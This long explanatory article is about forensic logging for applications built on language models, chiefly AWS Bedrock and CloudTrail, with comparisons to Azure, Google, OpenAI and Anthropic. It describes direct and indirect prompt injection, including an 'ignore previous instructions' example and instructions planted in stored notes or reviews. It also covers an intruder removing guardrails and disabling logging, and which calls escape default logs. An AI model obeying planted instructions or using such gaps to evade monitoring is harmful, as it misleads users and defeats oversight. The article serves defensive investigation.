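# Which logs reveal misuse of applications built on language models

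## How an application built on a language model works and where it leaves records

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An LLM-integrated application is software that sends text to such a model and shows, stores or acts on the reply. Examples include search chatbots, e-mail assistants, coding tools and the support chat on a shop's website. The text sent to the model is called the prompt. Besides what the user typed, it usually includes the developer's standing instructions, the earlier part of the conversation and perhaps documents that the application has looked up.

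When someone misuses an application built on a language model, an investigator has to work from the logs of several programs, often controlled by different companies. No single log covers the whole path from the user's input to the database, and how much each log contains depends largely on settings that someone chose or never reviewed before the incident.

### One request through a support assistant

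This section uses the example of an invented shop that sells kitchen appliances and has a support assistant on its website. The assistant runs on Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS) that hosts models and lets customers' software call them. The assistant can query a PostgreSQL database of orders and run a script on a Windows server to print return labels. The logging defaults described below are those of the real products.

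At 14:02, a customer writes on a shop's chat page that a kettle leaks and has to go back. The browser sends this message to the shop's web server. If the server runs nginx, the default log format in nginx's source code produces one line with the sender's network address, a user name, the time, the request line, the status code, the size of the reply, the referring page and the browser's description of itself. The format has no field for the request body, where a chat page normally puts the message, so the line shows that a browser used the chat page at 14:02 but not what the customer wrote.

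The application now assembles the prompt. It may record this in an application trace, its own record of one request, which can include assembled prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls. The trace can be the fullest record of all, but it contains only what the developer chose to capture. Many developers follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring data, which divides a trace into "spans", one for each operation. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a model call names the operation and the provider, and should normally give the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in and out. It includes the prompt, the reply, the retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tools only if the developer opts in.

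Next the application calls Bedrock, which can leave a provider record, meaning any log made by the company or cloud service that runs the model. One such log comes from CloudTrail, the AWS service that records calls to AWS interfaces. CloudTrail logs ordinary model calls without any setup, but the customer has to opt in and pay for it to log some other Bedrock operations. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes the caller, the time, the address and the model, but it has no prompt and its response field is empty.

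The model's first reply is not yet an answer for the customer. It is a tool call, a structured request from the model that the application run something, in this case a query for the customer's recent orders. As AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response* puts it, "the model doesn't directly call the tool". The shop's own code reads the request and runs the query. (Bedrock also has a server-side mode in which Bedrock runs the tool itself, through a function or gateway that the customer has registered. The shop's code then has no execution of its own to trace.)

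By default, PostgreSQL does not log the query it receives. According to its documentation, statement logging is set to "none", connection logging is off, and the lines that the server does write begin with only a time stamp and a process number. An administrator can turn on logging of the text of every statement and add the user name to each line. In the shop's case, that name would belong to a service account, a non-human identity that an application uses to connect to a database or cloud service, so it would be the same for every customer.

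The application then sends the database rows to the model in a second call. The sample program for Bedrock's Converse interface in AWS's *Client-side tool use* appends the tool's result to the list of messages and sends the whole list again. So one question from a customer produces at least two calls in the provider's logs, and the second contains the customer's message, the model's request for a query and the rows that came back. If the shop keeps the text of its model calls, it also keeps a copy of those rows, which the database's own log would not contain even if it recorded every statement.

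Once the model has the order, it outputs a request for a return label, and the shop's code starts the script. Windows can record the start of a process as event 4688. According to TrustedSec, a security consultancy, a properly configured event contains the new process, the account that started it, the parent process and the full command line. Recording the command line requires a separate policy setting, which Microsoft lists as not enabled by default. Without it, an investigator can see from the log that a script interpreter ran, but not which script it ran or with what arguments.

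Finally, the web page displays the answer. If the answer contains a link and the customer clicks it, the browser records the visit in its history. If the answer contains an image, the browser may fetch it from another server without a click, and the request can appear in the log of a network proxy, a server that relays an organisation's web traffic. A public shop cannot access these records because they are on the customer's device or network. A company whose employees use an internal assistant may run the proxy itself and so have access to its log.

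### Recording a call and recording its content

An invocation log is a record of a model call that includes the text of the prompt and the response. A downstream record is a log made by a system that acts on the model's output, such as a database, operating system, browser or network proxy. For the support assistant, the downstream records are the PostgreSQL log, event 4688 and whatever the browser or proxy keeps. The nginx line about the customer's message is not a downstream record, because it records the incoming request rather than an action taken on the model's output.

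CloudTrail's entry for a model call is a provider record, separate from Bedrock's invocation log, which is off by default. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* gives the invocation log's format. Each entry has the time, account, region, request number, model, caller, token counts, and request and response bodies. Bodies over 100 KB go into separate storage files.

Suppose a customer spends an evening trying to get other people's addresses out of the assistant. CloudTrail would show perhaps two hundred calls to one model, all from the application's usual identity and IP address, just as it might if many customers were asking about a faulty product. The invocation log would show the questions and answers, along with any database query the model generated. To confirm that the application ran the query, the investigator needs the result in the following call, the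 application trace or the database's log.

By default, nearly every store on the path records that an event happened but leaves out its content. nginx logs the request line but not the body, OpenTelemetry's conventions include token counts but not messages, and Windows logs the process without its arguments. PostgreSQL does not even log that a successful query ran. An organisation that has changed none of these settings can therefore often establish that something happened, but very little about what it was. There are decent reasons for these defaults. OpenTelemetry's documentation cites storage costs, regulation and the need to give fewer people access to users' data than to operational data. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that logged statements may contain plaintext passwords. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* recommends invocation logging but concedes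 that an organisation may decline it on privacy or legal grounds, since users type sensitive things into chat boxes.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Much of the misuse of these applications is prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it and indirect when it is in content the application reads.

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) gives a harmless example of direct prompt injection. The developer instructs the model to answer a question as a kind assistant. The user tells the model to ignore what came before and print "hello world", and the application does so.

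NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* gives an example of the indirect kind. An application answers questions about people's taste in books by looking up stored notes. Someone fills in a free-text field meant for a book title with an instruction to disregard all other evidence because everyone's favourite is *The Divine Comedy*. When another user later asks what Sonia Young enjoys, the search returns both the note about her, which mentions Sherlock Holmes, and the planted instruction, and the application answers *The Divine Comedy*. In the support assistant, the planted instruction could be in a product review.

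Prompt injection works because a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database can keep the two apart, so developers can properly fix SQL injection, the older attack of slipping commands into a database query. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix. If that is right, some attacks will get through, and the logs have to be good enough to find them. The post advises recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, tool use and calls to other services. It also suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts.

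Direct and indirect injections leave evidence in different places. A direct injection is in the user's message, so a single request contains it. An indirect injection is planted in a document, and the application may retrieve it weeks later while serving someone else. Even a trace that captures retrieved documents may not help much, because the minimum record under OpenTelemetry is each document's identifier and relevance score. If the attacker has since removed the injection from the document, the identifier leads only to the harmless version.

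### Who the misuser is

In the simplest case of misuse, the application's own user logs in and types the attack. The address in the web server log and the account in the application trace then belong to the attacker, or at least to the login the attacker used. In a plain chatbot, the attack mostly just gives that user an odd or forbidden answer. If the application has tools, the attack can also reach other people's data.

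A third party can plant instructions in text that the application later reads, without ever opening the chat. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of this attack, called indirect prompt injection, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The paper lists web pages, e-mails and code repositories as places to plant the text. The logs of the harmful request identify the victim as the user, because the victim's ordinary question caused the application to fetch the instructions. Any traces of the attacker are in the log of the review form or mail server that received the text. The paper also describes a case between direct and indirect injection, in which a website slips instructions into text that a visitor copies and pastes into a chatbot. Every log of that session would show a direct injection by the visitor,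 who did not know the instructions were there.

A thief who uses the application's credentials may bypass the application altogether. In an example from the incident responders at AWS, an intruder finds credentials in a public code repository, explores the Bedrock set-up, requests access to further models, removes the guardrails (filters on what goes into and comes out of the model) and uploads false data to the store that the application consults. None of this passes through the chat page, so it does not appear in the web server log or the application trace. It does appear in the provider record under a valid identity, and the clue is an unfamiliar address or an operation that the application never performs. Invocation logging was off in the example, so the responders could not establish what the intruder had asked the models. Even when it is on, an intruder with enough privileges can delete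 the logging configuration, although CloudTrail records the deletion.

### Four questions for every case

Whoever misused the application, an investigator wants to know who made the request, what the model was told, what the application then did, and what effect it had. AWS's responders group similar questions under seven headings. Several of these concern changes to the cloud set-up and matter most when credentials have leaked.

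The last two questions are easy to confuse. A record that the application sent a command to delete an order answers the third question, but not the fourth, whether the order was deleted, because the database may have refused the command. The first question is ambiguous because "who" may mean the customer or the software acting for the customer, and logs further along the path tend to identify the software. For example, when a Bedrock application causes another AWS service to send an e-mail, the address field in the log can contain "bedrock.amazonaws.com". Bedrock's invocation log has an optional field in which the application can tag a call, such as with a customer number, and AWS notes that this is the only field the caller supplies. If the developer has not used it, the log identifies only the application.

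A log can answer one of the four questions and hold nothing on the rest. For the support assistant, the stores compare as follows.

| Record | Who made the request | What the model was told | What the application did | What effect it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server log | Network address and time | Nothing, if the message is in the body | Nothing | Status and size of the reply |
| Application trace | The customer, if the developer adds an identifier | The full prompt, if content capture is on | Tool names; arguments if captured | Tool results, if captured |
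| CloudTrail entry for a model call | The application's identity and address | Nothing | Only that it called a model | Nothing |
| Invocation log (off by default) | The application's identity; the customer only if tagged | The full prompt | The tool calls that the model asked for | Whatever the application reported back to the model |
| Database log | The service account, if the log line includes it | Nothing | The query text, if statement logging is on | Errors, but not the rows returned |
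| Process log | The account that ran the script | Nothing | The program; its arguments if enabled | Nothing beyond the start of the process |
| Browser or proxy log | The user's device or address | Nothing | Nothing directly | Which outside address the browser contacted |

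## What AWS records when an application calls a model

The shop's support assistant calls a model on Bedrock at least twice for each question about an order, and CloudTrail records each call in an entry of about a kilobyte. By default, these entries are the only per-call record a shop gets from AWS. Applications usually call Bedrock models with the InvokeModel or Converse operation, and AWS publishes a sample InvokeModel entry from October 2023.

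### The fields of a CloudTrail entry

The sample entry starts with the caller's identity. The caller here is a user in IAM, AWS's system of identities and permissions, and the entry includes the user's name, the account number and the access key ID. A deployed application more often calls Bedrock under a role, a set of permissions that it takes on for a limited time, in which case the entry identifies the role and the session. Neither kind of entry identifies the customer who typed the question.

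Another field, invokedBy, appears only when an AWS service made the call on the account's behalf. AWS's incident responders treat its absence as evidence that someone used the credentials directly. That would not distinguish a thief's calls from the support assistant's, because the shop's own code also calls Bedrock directly.

The time in the sample is 21:58:59 UTC. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, this is when the request was completed, by the clock of the AWS machine that provides the service. If a model takes forty seconds to answer, the CloudTrail time can therefore be forty seconds later than the time the application logged when it sent the prompt, so anyone matching the two logs by time has to allow for the delay.

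The next fields give the source address and describe the client software. For the support assistant, the address would be that of the shop's server. The client in the sample is version 1.28.62 of Boto3, AWS's Python library, running on macOS. An application on a Linux server makes all its calls with the same few library versions, so a call from a Mac under the same identity would be worth investigating. But the client supplies its own description, so a careful thief can copy the application's.

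The request parameters contain only the model's identifier. In the sample, the model is a version of Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images. The caller must also have sent a description of the image, but the entry doesn't include it.

The response field is null, which does not mean that the call failed. According to AWS's field reference, this field is only for actions that create, update or delete something. A model call returns text but changes no resource in the account, which is probably why Bedrock leaves the field empty.

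CloudTrail normally records an error code and message when a call fails. But Sysdig, a cloud security company, found that after 8 July 2024 these fields were missing for some invalid InvokeModel and Converse calls to Bedrock, so these failures looked like successful calls. Token counts are a better sign that the model answered, and newer entries can include them. AWS shows a Converse entry from a September 2025 intrusion that records 944 input tokens, 126 output tokens and the caller's limit of 1,024 tokens on the reply, but not the prompt or the reply itself.

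### Streamed replies and double counting

Many chat applications display an answer while the model is still generating it, using the streaming versions of the two operations, InvokeModelWithResponseStream and ConverseStream. The token counts of a streamed reply are not available until the stream ends, so the entry for the call cannot include them. AWS explains that Bedrock records them afterwards in another entry, the stream-completion event.

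AWS's sample of this event, from May 2026, records 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens. It has no request parameters, and the model's name is in a list of resources instead. The sample also shows that the model ran in us-east-1, one of the geographical areas that AWS calls Regions, although the entry belongs to another Region, us-west-2.

A stream-completion event has the same operation name, identity, address and client software as the call that produced it. Only the event type distinguishes them. It is "AwsApiCall" for the call and "AwsServiceEvent" for the completion. An analyst who counts all entries named ConverseStream will get twice the true number of calls. If the customer has turned on data events for Bedrock, CloudTrail adds a data-event copy of each entry, so one streamed call produces four. A question to the support assistant that needs two calls could then produce eight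 entries. An alert set to go off at 100 entries an hour would go off at 25 calls, and that number would change whenever someone turned data events on or off.

AWS advises counting only entries of type AwsApiCall. It also warns against mistaking a stream-completion event for a request that an access policy failed to block. This could easily happen if, during an incident, the shop blocks the assistant's role while a reply is still streaming. The completion event may then have a later time than the block and look like a new, successful call. The analyst can check using a field that contains the original call's request number.

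Token counts measure the amount of text, which is sometimes a useful clue. If the call that returns database rows to the model usually has 900 input tokens and one day has 18,000, the query may have returned far more rows than it should. But a long conversation also raises the count, because the application resends the whole history with every call, and CloudTrail doesn't show which one caused the increase.

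### Management events and data events

CloudTrail logs management events by default, but it logs data events only if the customer selects and pays for them. AWS classifies the main operations on Bedrock's bedrock-runtime endpoint (InvokeModel, Converse and their streaming versions) as management events, although the name "data event" might seem to fit a model call better. CloudTrail therefore logs these calls by default.

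A customer that has never opened CloudTrail can still look up its model calls from the past 90 days. AWS shows them at no charge in a view called Event history, one Region at a time. To keep entries longer, the customer has to set up a trail, which delivers copies to a storage bucket. The copies stay there indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit.

Other Bedrock operations are data events, including two-way streaming and some operations for asynchronous calls, where the application collects the result later. So are calls to the services that AWS has built on top of the models:

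- Agents, which plan steps and call tools on Bedrock's side (InvokeAgent and InvokeInlineAgent)
- Knowledge bases, which search the customer's documents (Retrieve and RetrieveAndGenerate)
- Flows, which chain several steps together (InvokeFlow)
- Guardrails, which filter prompts and replies (ApplyGuardrail)

The customer has to select each type of resource separately, so a trail that logs agents may still miss knowledge bases. This matters for indirect prompt injection, because instructions that an attacker has planted in a document reach the application through the Retrieve call, and CloudTrail does not record that call by default.

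The agent events now apply mainly to older applications. According to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, AWS closed Bedrock Agents to new customers on 30 July 2026 and refers them to AgentCore, a different product.

Some third-party guides misdescribe the default. Prowler's *CloudTrail logs Amazon Bedrock API calls for security auditing*, a page about one check in a tool that audits cloud accounts, states that "Management events do not capture InvokeModel". AWS's list and its sample entry, whose category field reads "Management", both contradict this. The mistake is understandable given the names, but a responder who believes it may conclude that no record of the calls exists and never open Event history. Prowler's advice to turn on invocation logging as well is sound.

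### The bedrock-mantle endpoint

Bedrock has two endpoints, the web addresses to which applications send model requests. The newer one, bedrock-mantle, accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their own services. AWS introduced OpenAI-compatible interfaces on Bedrock in December 2025. Both endpoints use the same engine to run the models, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, but their logging is quite different.

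Every inference call on bedrock-mantle is a data event, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. By default, CloudTrail does not record data events, but it does record management events, which on this endpoint include listing the models, creating projects and starting fine-tuning jobs. If a thief lists the available models and then uses one, the default log contains the listing but not the inference calls.

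Once the customer turns on data events, the entries are much like those for bedrock-runtime. AWS's sample entry includes the caller, time, address and model, lists OpenAI's Python library as the client, and has a null response. It also shows whether the caller used a bearer token, a key that gives access to whoever holds it. Another field contains metadata from the caller, such as a team name, which CloudTrail copies word for word. A developer could use this field for a customer number. AWS warns against putting secrets in it.

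Entries from bedrock-mantle have a different event source and different resource types, so even with data events turned on, a search or alert for the ordinary Bedrock source name will not find them.

Recording these calls costs little. AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events it delivers to storage. If the shop answered 10,000 questions a day with two calls each, it would pay about 60 cents a month, plus storage.

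Without data events, the customer still has some statistics. Since June 2026, bedrock-mantle has sent counts of calls, tokens and client errors to the monitoring service CloudWatch, broken down by account, project and model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs*. A night of heavy misuse would probably raise these counts noticeably, but the metrics do not identify the caller or the address the calls came from.

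A developer may be using bedrock-mantle without having considered logging. An application written for OpenAI's library can move to either bedrock-mantle or bedrock-runtime with a new base address and key. AWS began recommending bedrock-runtime for most new applications on 15 August 2026. Its sample code for 49 models from other companies pointed to bedrock-mantle until AWS changed it four days later. Applications built from the earlier samples probably still use bedrock-mantle.

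Other developers need bedrock-mantle for features available only there, such as background jobs and tools that Bedrock runs itself, including web search. Logging matters a great deal for these applications because a web-searching assistant reads text that anyone can publish. AWS offers guardrails only on bedrock-runtime, so guardrail events cannot replace the missing call records.

### What a guardrail event reveals

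Guardrail entries come closest of any in CloudTrail to describing content. When a guardrail evaluates a prompt or a reply, Bedrock can log an ApplyGuardrail event with the category the guardrail detected and the action it took. In AWS's sample event, from August 2026, one guardrail detected violence in a model's input with high confidence, a second detected an e-mail address, and the event lists both as blocked. The event has no field for the text, so an investigator learns that the prompt contained an e-mail address but not which one.

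Guardrails can also filter for prompt attacks. Events in that category would be the only direct evidence in CloudTrail of attempted injections, and they would cover only the attempts that the filter recognised. The source field distinguishes input from output, but a model's input includes documents as well as the customer's message, so an instruction planted in a product review could look the same in the event as one that the customer typed.

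In the sample, the request specified one guardrail and the organisation enforced the other. When several guardrails evaluate the same call, the event includes one assessment for each, in no guaranteed order, and doesn't identify which guardrail made which assessment. If only enforced guardrails applied, the identifier field contains only the word "ENFORCED". AWS refers customers to the guardrail's trace for details.

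Guardrail events are data events, so CloudTrail does not record them by default either. A company's guardrail can therefore block attacks every day without leaving any record in CloudTrail.

### Invocation logging

Bedrock logs the text of prompts and replies only if the customer has turned on invocation logging. CloudTrail data events add more log entries, but those entries don't include the prompt. AWS's incident responders say in their advice on investigating stolen credentials that nobody can recover the text if invocation logging was off at the time.

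Invocation logging is off by default, and the customer has to turn it on separately in each Region. AWS requires the log destination to be in the same account and Region as the calls. A company that runs its assistant in one Region and logs only there has no text from calls that an intruder makes in another Region, as the intruder did in September 2025.

The customer can send logs to CloudWatch Logs, which allows searches of recent entries, to a bucket in Amazon S3, AWS's file storage, or to both. In either destination, the log entry includes bodies of up to 100 KB. Larger bodies and binary data such as images go into separate files, which can be stored only in S3, and the log entry then contains a reference to them. If a customer has chosen CloudWatch Logs and given no S3 location for large data, the larger bodies are presumably not saved.

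A prompt can reach 100 KB without being extraordinary. AWS's streaming sample has 18,694 input tokens, which is about 75 KB at roughly four characters per token. Long conversations also reach 100 KB. If an attacker makes dozens of attempts in one conversation, the later prompts may therefore be stored in separate files instead of the searchable entries, and an analyst who searches only the entries would miss them.

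The customer also chooses which kinds of data to log: text, images, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text for searching) and video. When an application attaches an image or a document to a Converse call, Bedrock logs the attachment only in S3, and only if the customer has turned on image logging there. If the planted instructions were in a PDF, a shop that logs only to CloudWatch Logs could have its customer's innocent question and the model's strange answer, but not the PDF that caused it.

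Two fields help connect an entry to other records. The requestId field identifies the call, as the similarly named field in CloudTrail does. The requestMetadata field contains the application's own labels. Converse accepted these labels from the start, and AWS extended them to InvokeModel in May 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution*). They are not available on bedrock-runtime for the Responses API, one of the OpenAI-compatible interfaces, so the log can contain the full text of those calls with no label identifying the customer.

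Invocation logging does not cover every operation. AWS lists InvokeModel, Converse, their streaming versions, and OpenAI-compatible calls on bedrock-runtime. It does not list two-way streaming or calls to agents, knowledge bases or flows, although these last three may call a model in turn.

AWS's documentation as of 2 September 2026 says that model invocation logging excludes calls through the bedrock-mantle endpoint. A customer had already asked about this on re:Post, AWS's support forum, in a post titled *bedrock mantle endpoint activity missing from cloudwatch model invocation logs*. The accepted answer describes the gap as expected behaviour and suggests CloudTrail as one workaround, which helps only if data events are on. The exclusion probably still held in early December 2026, because AWS appears to have announced no change and its late November comparison of the two endpoints does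 not mention invocation logging. A customer can check by sending a test message with a distinctive phrase through the endpoint and searching the invocation log for it.

The text of some calls may survive outside the logs. The Responses API stores each response by default so that an application can continue a conversation without resending the history, and the response's owner can retrieve it later by its identifier. On bedrock-mantle, the CloudTrail entry for a follow-up call includes the previous response's identifier, so an investigator could use the log to find the stored copy if data event logging was on. An intruder with the right permissions could delete the stored copy, and CloudTrail records that deletion only as a data event.

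Someone with enough access can also interfere with invocation logging itself, either by deleting its configuration or by using the operation that turns it on to send entries somewhere analysts don't look. *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, from the search and security software company Elastic, describes an alert for both changes. Elastic recommends checking what the same identity did before and after the change, including whether it first read the logging configuration and whether it then called models. Planned migrations set off the same alert, so the analyst has to compare it with the list of approved changes.

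### Why call records leave out the text

AWS's CloudTrail documentation gives no explicit reason for leaving prompts out of the entries for model calls. AWS describes CloudTrail as a service for auditing, security monitoring and troubleshooting that tracks what users do in an account and which interfaces they call. AWS says data events are off by default because they are often high in volume, and it charges extra for them. It also warns bedrock-mantle customers against putting sensitive values in metadata, because CloudTrail would log them verbatim.

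The rest is inference, starting with CloudTrail's purpose. A record of who deleted which database and when is enough to hold that person accountable. The same kind of record is enough for AWS's examples of suspicious activity on Bedrock, such as a user who logs in from a new location and removes a guardrail. Such a record is poorly suited to model calls, because every call is the same action on the same model and whether it was misuse depends on the text.

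AWS probably also leaves prompts out of these entries because of their size. It limits the request parameters in an entry to 100 KB and a whole event to 256 KB, though customers can raise the event limit to 1 MB in some stores. When the parameters exceed their limit, CloudTrail omits all of them instead of truncating them. If the parameters included prompts, a long prompt would remove the model's name from the entry too, and an attacker could cause this deliberately by adding filler.

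Volume and cost matter more for the text than for the call records. At 600,000 calls a month, call records of 1 KB each take up 0.6 GB. If every prompt were as long as the one in AWS's streaming sample, the text would take up about 45 GB. Much of that would be repetition, because the application resends the earlier turns of a conversation with each new one. Over 20 turns that each add 1 KB, it sends 210 KB in total.

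Confidentiality seems the strongest reason to keep prompts out of CloudTrail. AWS suggests that security administrators, developers and auditors can each have their own trail. If CloudTrail contained prompts, all three groups would receive whatever users had typed into the chat, and by default their copies would never expire. Invocation logging puts the text in a separate store, where the AWS customer can set narrower permissions and a shorter retention period.

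The separate store is off by default, though none of this requires it to be. Turning it on by default would be difficult in practice because the customer has to create a destination before Bedrock can write to it. But with the store off, many organisations will discover only when they need the text that it wasn't saved.

The following table compares the main kinds of call on Bedrock.

| Call | Event class in CloudTrail | Default state | Does a log keep the text? |
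|---|---|---|---|
| InvokeModel and Converse on bedrock-runtime, including streaming | Management event | Logged | Only the invocation log, if the customer has turned it on |
| End of a streamed reply on bedrock-runtime | Stream-completion event | Logged in addition to the call | No, only token counts |
| Two-way streaming on bedrock-runtime | Data event | Not logged | Not on the list for invocation logging |
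| Agents, knowledge bases and flows | Data event | Not logged | Not on the list for invocation logging, though model calls they make may be |
| Guardrail evaluation | Data event | Not logged | No, only the category and the action |
| All inference on bedrock-mantle | Data event | Not logged | No, though the Responses API may store a copy |

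## What Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic record by default

If the shop had built its support assistant on another company's service, an investigator would find different records from those on Bedrock. Some are logs that the shop can read, and others are copies of prompts and replies that the provider keeps to detect abuse, which the shop may not be able to access directly. Either kind can contain text that the other lacks.

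### Customer logs on Azure and Google Cloud

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud, generates logs of operations automatically. But according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*, customers must route the logs to Azure Monitor to save or search them. A customer who hadn't set up routing before an incident would have usage metrics but no log entries.

Journey of the Geek (2023), a practitioner's blog about Azure, found that entries in Microsoft's RequestResponse log for the service contained very little, despite its name, and at first omitted even the identity of the calling application. An update from January 2024 reports that entries now include the caller's ID in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, but for the support assistant this ID would be the same for every customer. Microsoft's *Implement logging and monitoring for Azure OpenAI models*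 confirms that default logging does not record prompts, tokens or models. An entry therefore has less detail than one in CloudTrail, which at least identifies the model.

A customer can keep the text of prompts and completions by putting a gateway between the application and the model. In Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway product, the administrator turns on a diagnostic setting for model logs and then enables message logging for all or selected interfaces. Under Microsoft's instructions, the administrator selects prompts and completions separately and enters a size for each, such as 32,768 bytes. The prompt in AWS's streaming sample would be more than twice that size, so it is worth testing the setting with a long conversation.

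The gateway writes the caller's address to one table and the model name and token counts to another. Microsoft includes a correlation identifier in both so that an analyst can join records of the same request. The gateway can also log prompts and completions for models hosted elsewhere, including on Bedrock. But it logs only the calls that pass through it, so a thief with a key to the model service could avoid the log by calling the service directly, unless the shop has blocked that route.

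Google's equivalent service is Vertex AI, which Google Cloud now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's audit logs always record administrative changes, but data access logging has long been off by default for nearly every service. Model calls normally count as data access, so the audit logs are unlikely to have an entry for each call unless the customer has turned on data access logging.

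Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* describes a separate feature that writes the text of prompts and replies to a table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The developer turns it on in code for a particular model, project and location, so if an intruder calls a different model, the table probably won't contain the intruder's prompts.

The developer also sets a sampling rate, the fraction of requests to log. At a rate of 0.1, there is a 90% chance that the text of a single injected request won't be logged. If an attacker needs twenty attempts and Google samples each independently, there is an 88% chance of logging the text of at least one, though perhaps not the one that worked. Google's example uses a rate of 1.0, which logs every request.

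Google Cloud supports request-response logging for Anthropic's models only on regional endpoints. An application that uses the global or a multi-regional endpoint has no such log, however it is configured. Bedrock's bedrock-mantle endpoint has a similar gap, so on both services the endpoint an application calls determines whether the customer can log the text.

### Stored responses and audit feeds at OpenAI and Anthropic

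OpenAI distinguishes abuse-monitoring logs from application state, the data a feature saves in order to work. The Responses API, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for text, saves response data for at least 30 days by default. The other, Chat Completions, saves none by default except audio output, which it keeps for an hour.

The Responses API stores responses by default, so a shop that uses it may have a record of what its assistant said without having set up a log. If the developer has set the "store" parameter to false, there is normally no stored response to retrieve. Developers should record the identifiers of stored responses in their own traces, because an investigator may otherwise struggle to match a response to a customer.

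OpenAI's audit-log interface, launched in 2024, lists user actions and configuration changes, such as the creation of a key. It can help trace a leaked credential, but it does not log prompts.

Anthropic's audit export, the Compliance API, returns different data for different products. For Claude Enterprise, which companies buy for their own staff, it can return chats and files. The sample event in Anthropic's *Compliance API* includes an employee's e-mail address, network address and browser, and the identifier of a newly created chat. An investigator with the right key can then fetch the chat itself.

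Developers build applications on a separate product, the Claude Platform. On that platform, the Compliance API provides an Activity Feed of logins, setting changes and actions on files, but Anthropic states that the feed does not log interactions with the model. If someone used a stolen key to send prompts, the feed might show who created the key but would not contain the calls.

Anthropic keeps the feed for six years, but recording begins only when the customer first enables the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* warns that activity during any later period when the API is off cannot be recovered. An intruder with administrator rights could presumably turn the API off to hide further changes.

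Two recent additions fill part of the gap. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 29 October 2026 introduce usage reports that a customer can break down by model, workspace, API key and the account behind each request. A stolen key that suddenly uses fifty times its normal number of tokens should stand out in these reports. On 14 October, Anthropic launched a beta feature that sends trace data about Messages API requests to a monitoring service, once the customer has added that service as a destination. The API itself can emit this data, so the traces might include a thief's calls as well as the application's.

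### Copies that providers keep to detect abuse

By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. They may contain prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, which are programs that label text as possibly harmful. Setting "store" to false does not turn these logs off. *PSA*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, points out that malicious users would otherwise choose that setting.

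OpenAI keeps these logs to enforce its own policies. A shop that needs text from them would have to ask OpenAI before the default retention period ends. If the shop takes six weeks to discover that a poisoned product review has been redirecting refunds, that period has already passed.

Anthropic's documents are less consistent. A June 2026 version of *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says Anthropic will delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. The November version of *API and data retention* says Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for some of its most capable models. Both can be true because 30 days is an upper limit, but an investigator shouldn't count on a copy existing for models outside that exception.

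The exception is for what Anthropic calls Covered Models, which as of November 2026 were the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models from version 5 onwards. Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention for them because some misuse is detectable only across many requests, according to its *Covered Models*. The rule also applies when a customer reaches these models through Microsoft, Google or AWS. On Google's platform and AWS's Bedrock, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment, so anyone who needs it may have to ask that provider rather than Anthropic. For other models, cloud customers have to check their platform's terms.

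If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Once the text is deleted, any remaining scores would show that a classifier flagged the conversation, but not exactly what the user typed.

When an application's customers share one API account, the provider has difficulty telling a misuser from the rest. Since 20 October 2026, developers have been able to create user profiles that identify the end customer behind each request to Anthropic. Anthropic can then restrict that customer without blocking the whole application, and the developer can see the restriction. If the shop had assigned profiles before the misuse, a restriction would give it a lead from Anthropic's records, which it cannot otherwise read.

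### Zero data retention

Under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider does not keep the text of prompts and responses after it has answered. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for this, and Anthropic arranges it through its sales team.

Suppose an employee notices after 20 days that a shop's support assistant has been giving out other people's addresses. Under OpenAI's default terms, the text of those conversations may still be in the abuse-monitoring logs and, if the application uses the Responses API, in stored responses. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI excludes customer content from the logs and treats "store" as false even when a request sets it to true, so an identifier in the shop's trace would not match any stored response.

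ZDR restricts only the provider. The shop can still keep the text in its application trace or at a gateway, and probably has to if it wants to investigate such incidents. If a privacy team chose ZDR to reduce the number of copies, somebody needs to decide whether the shop should keep one and for how long.

Despite the name, some data can be kept under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years. OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible for ZDR, and may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag. The retained data is therefore likely to be skewed towards obvious abuse. If an instruction in a product review makes the assistant look up the wrong order, this may resemble ordinary customer service, and the classifiers might not flag it.

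Zero data retention (ZDR) does not cover some features. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from code-execution containers for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until someone deletes them or they expire. Its API does not block ZDR customers from using these features. OpenAI also excludes files, batches and stored conversations from ZDR. Investigators should therefore check which features an application used before concluding that the provider has no data.

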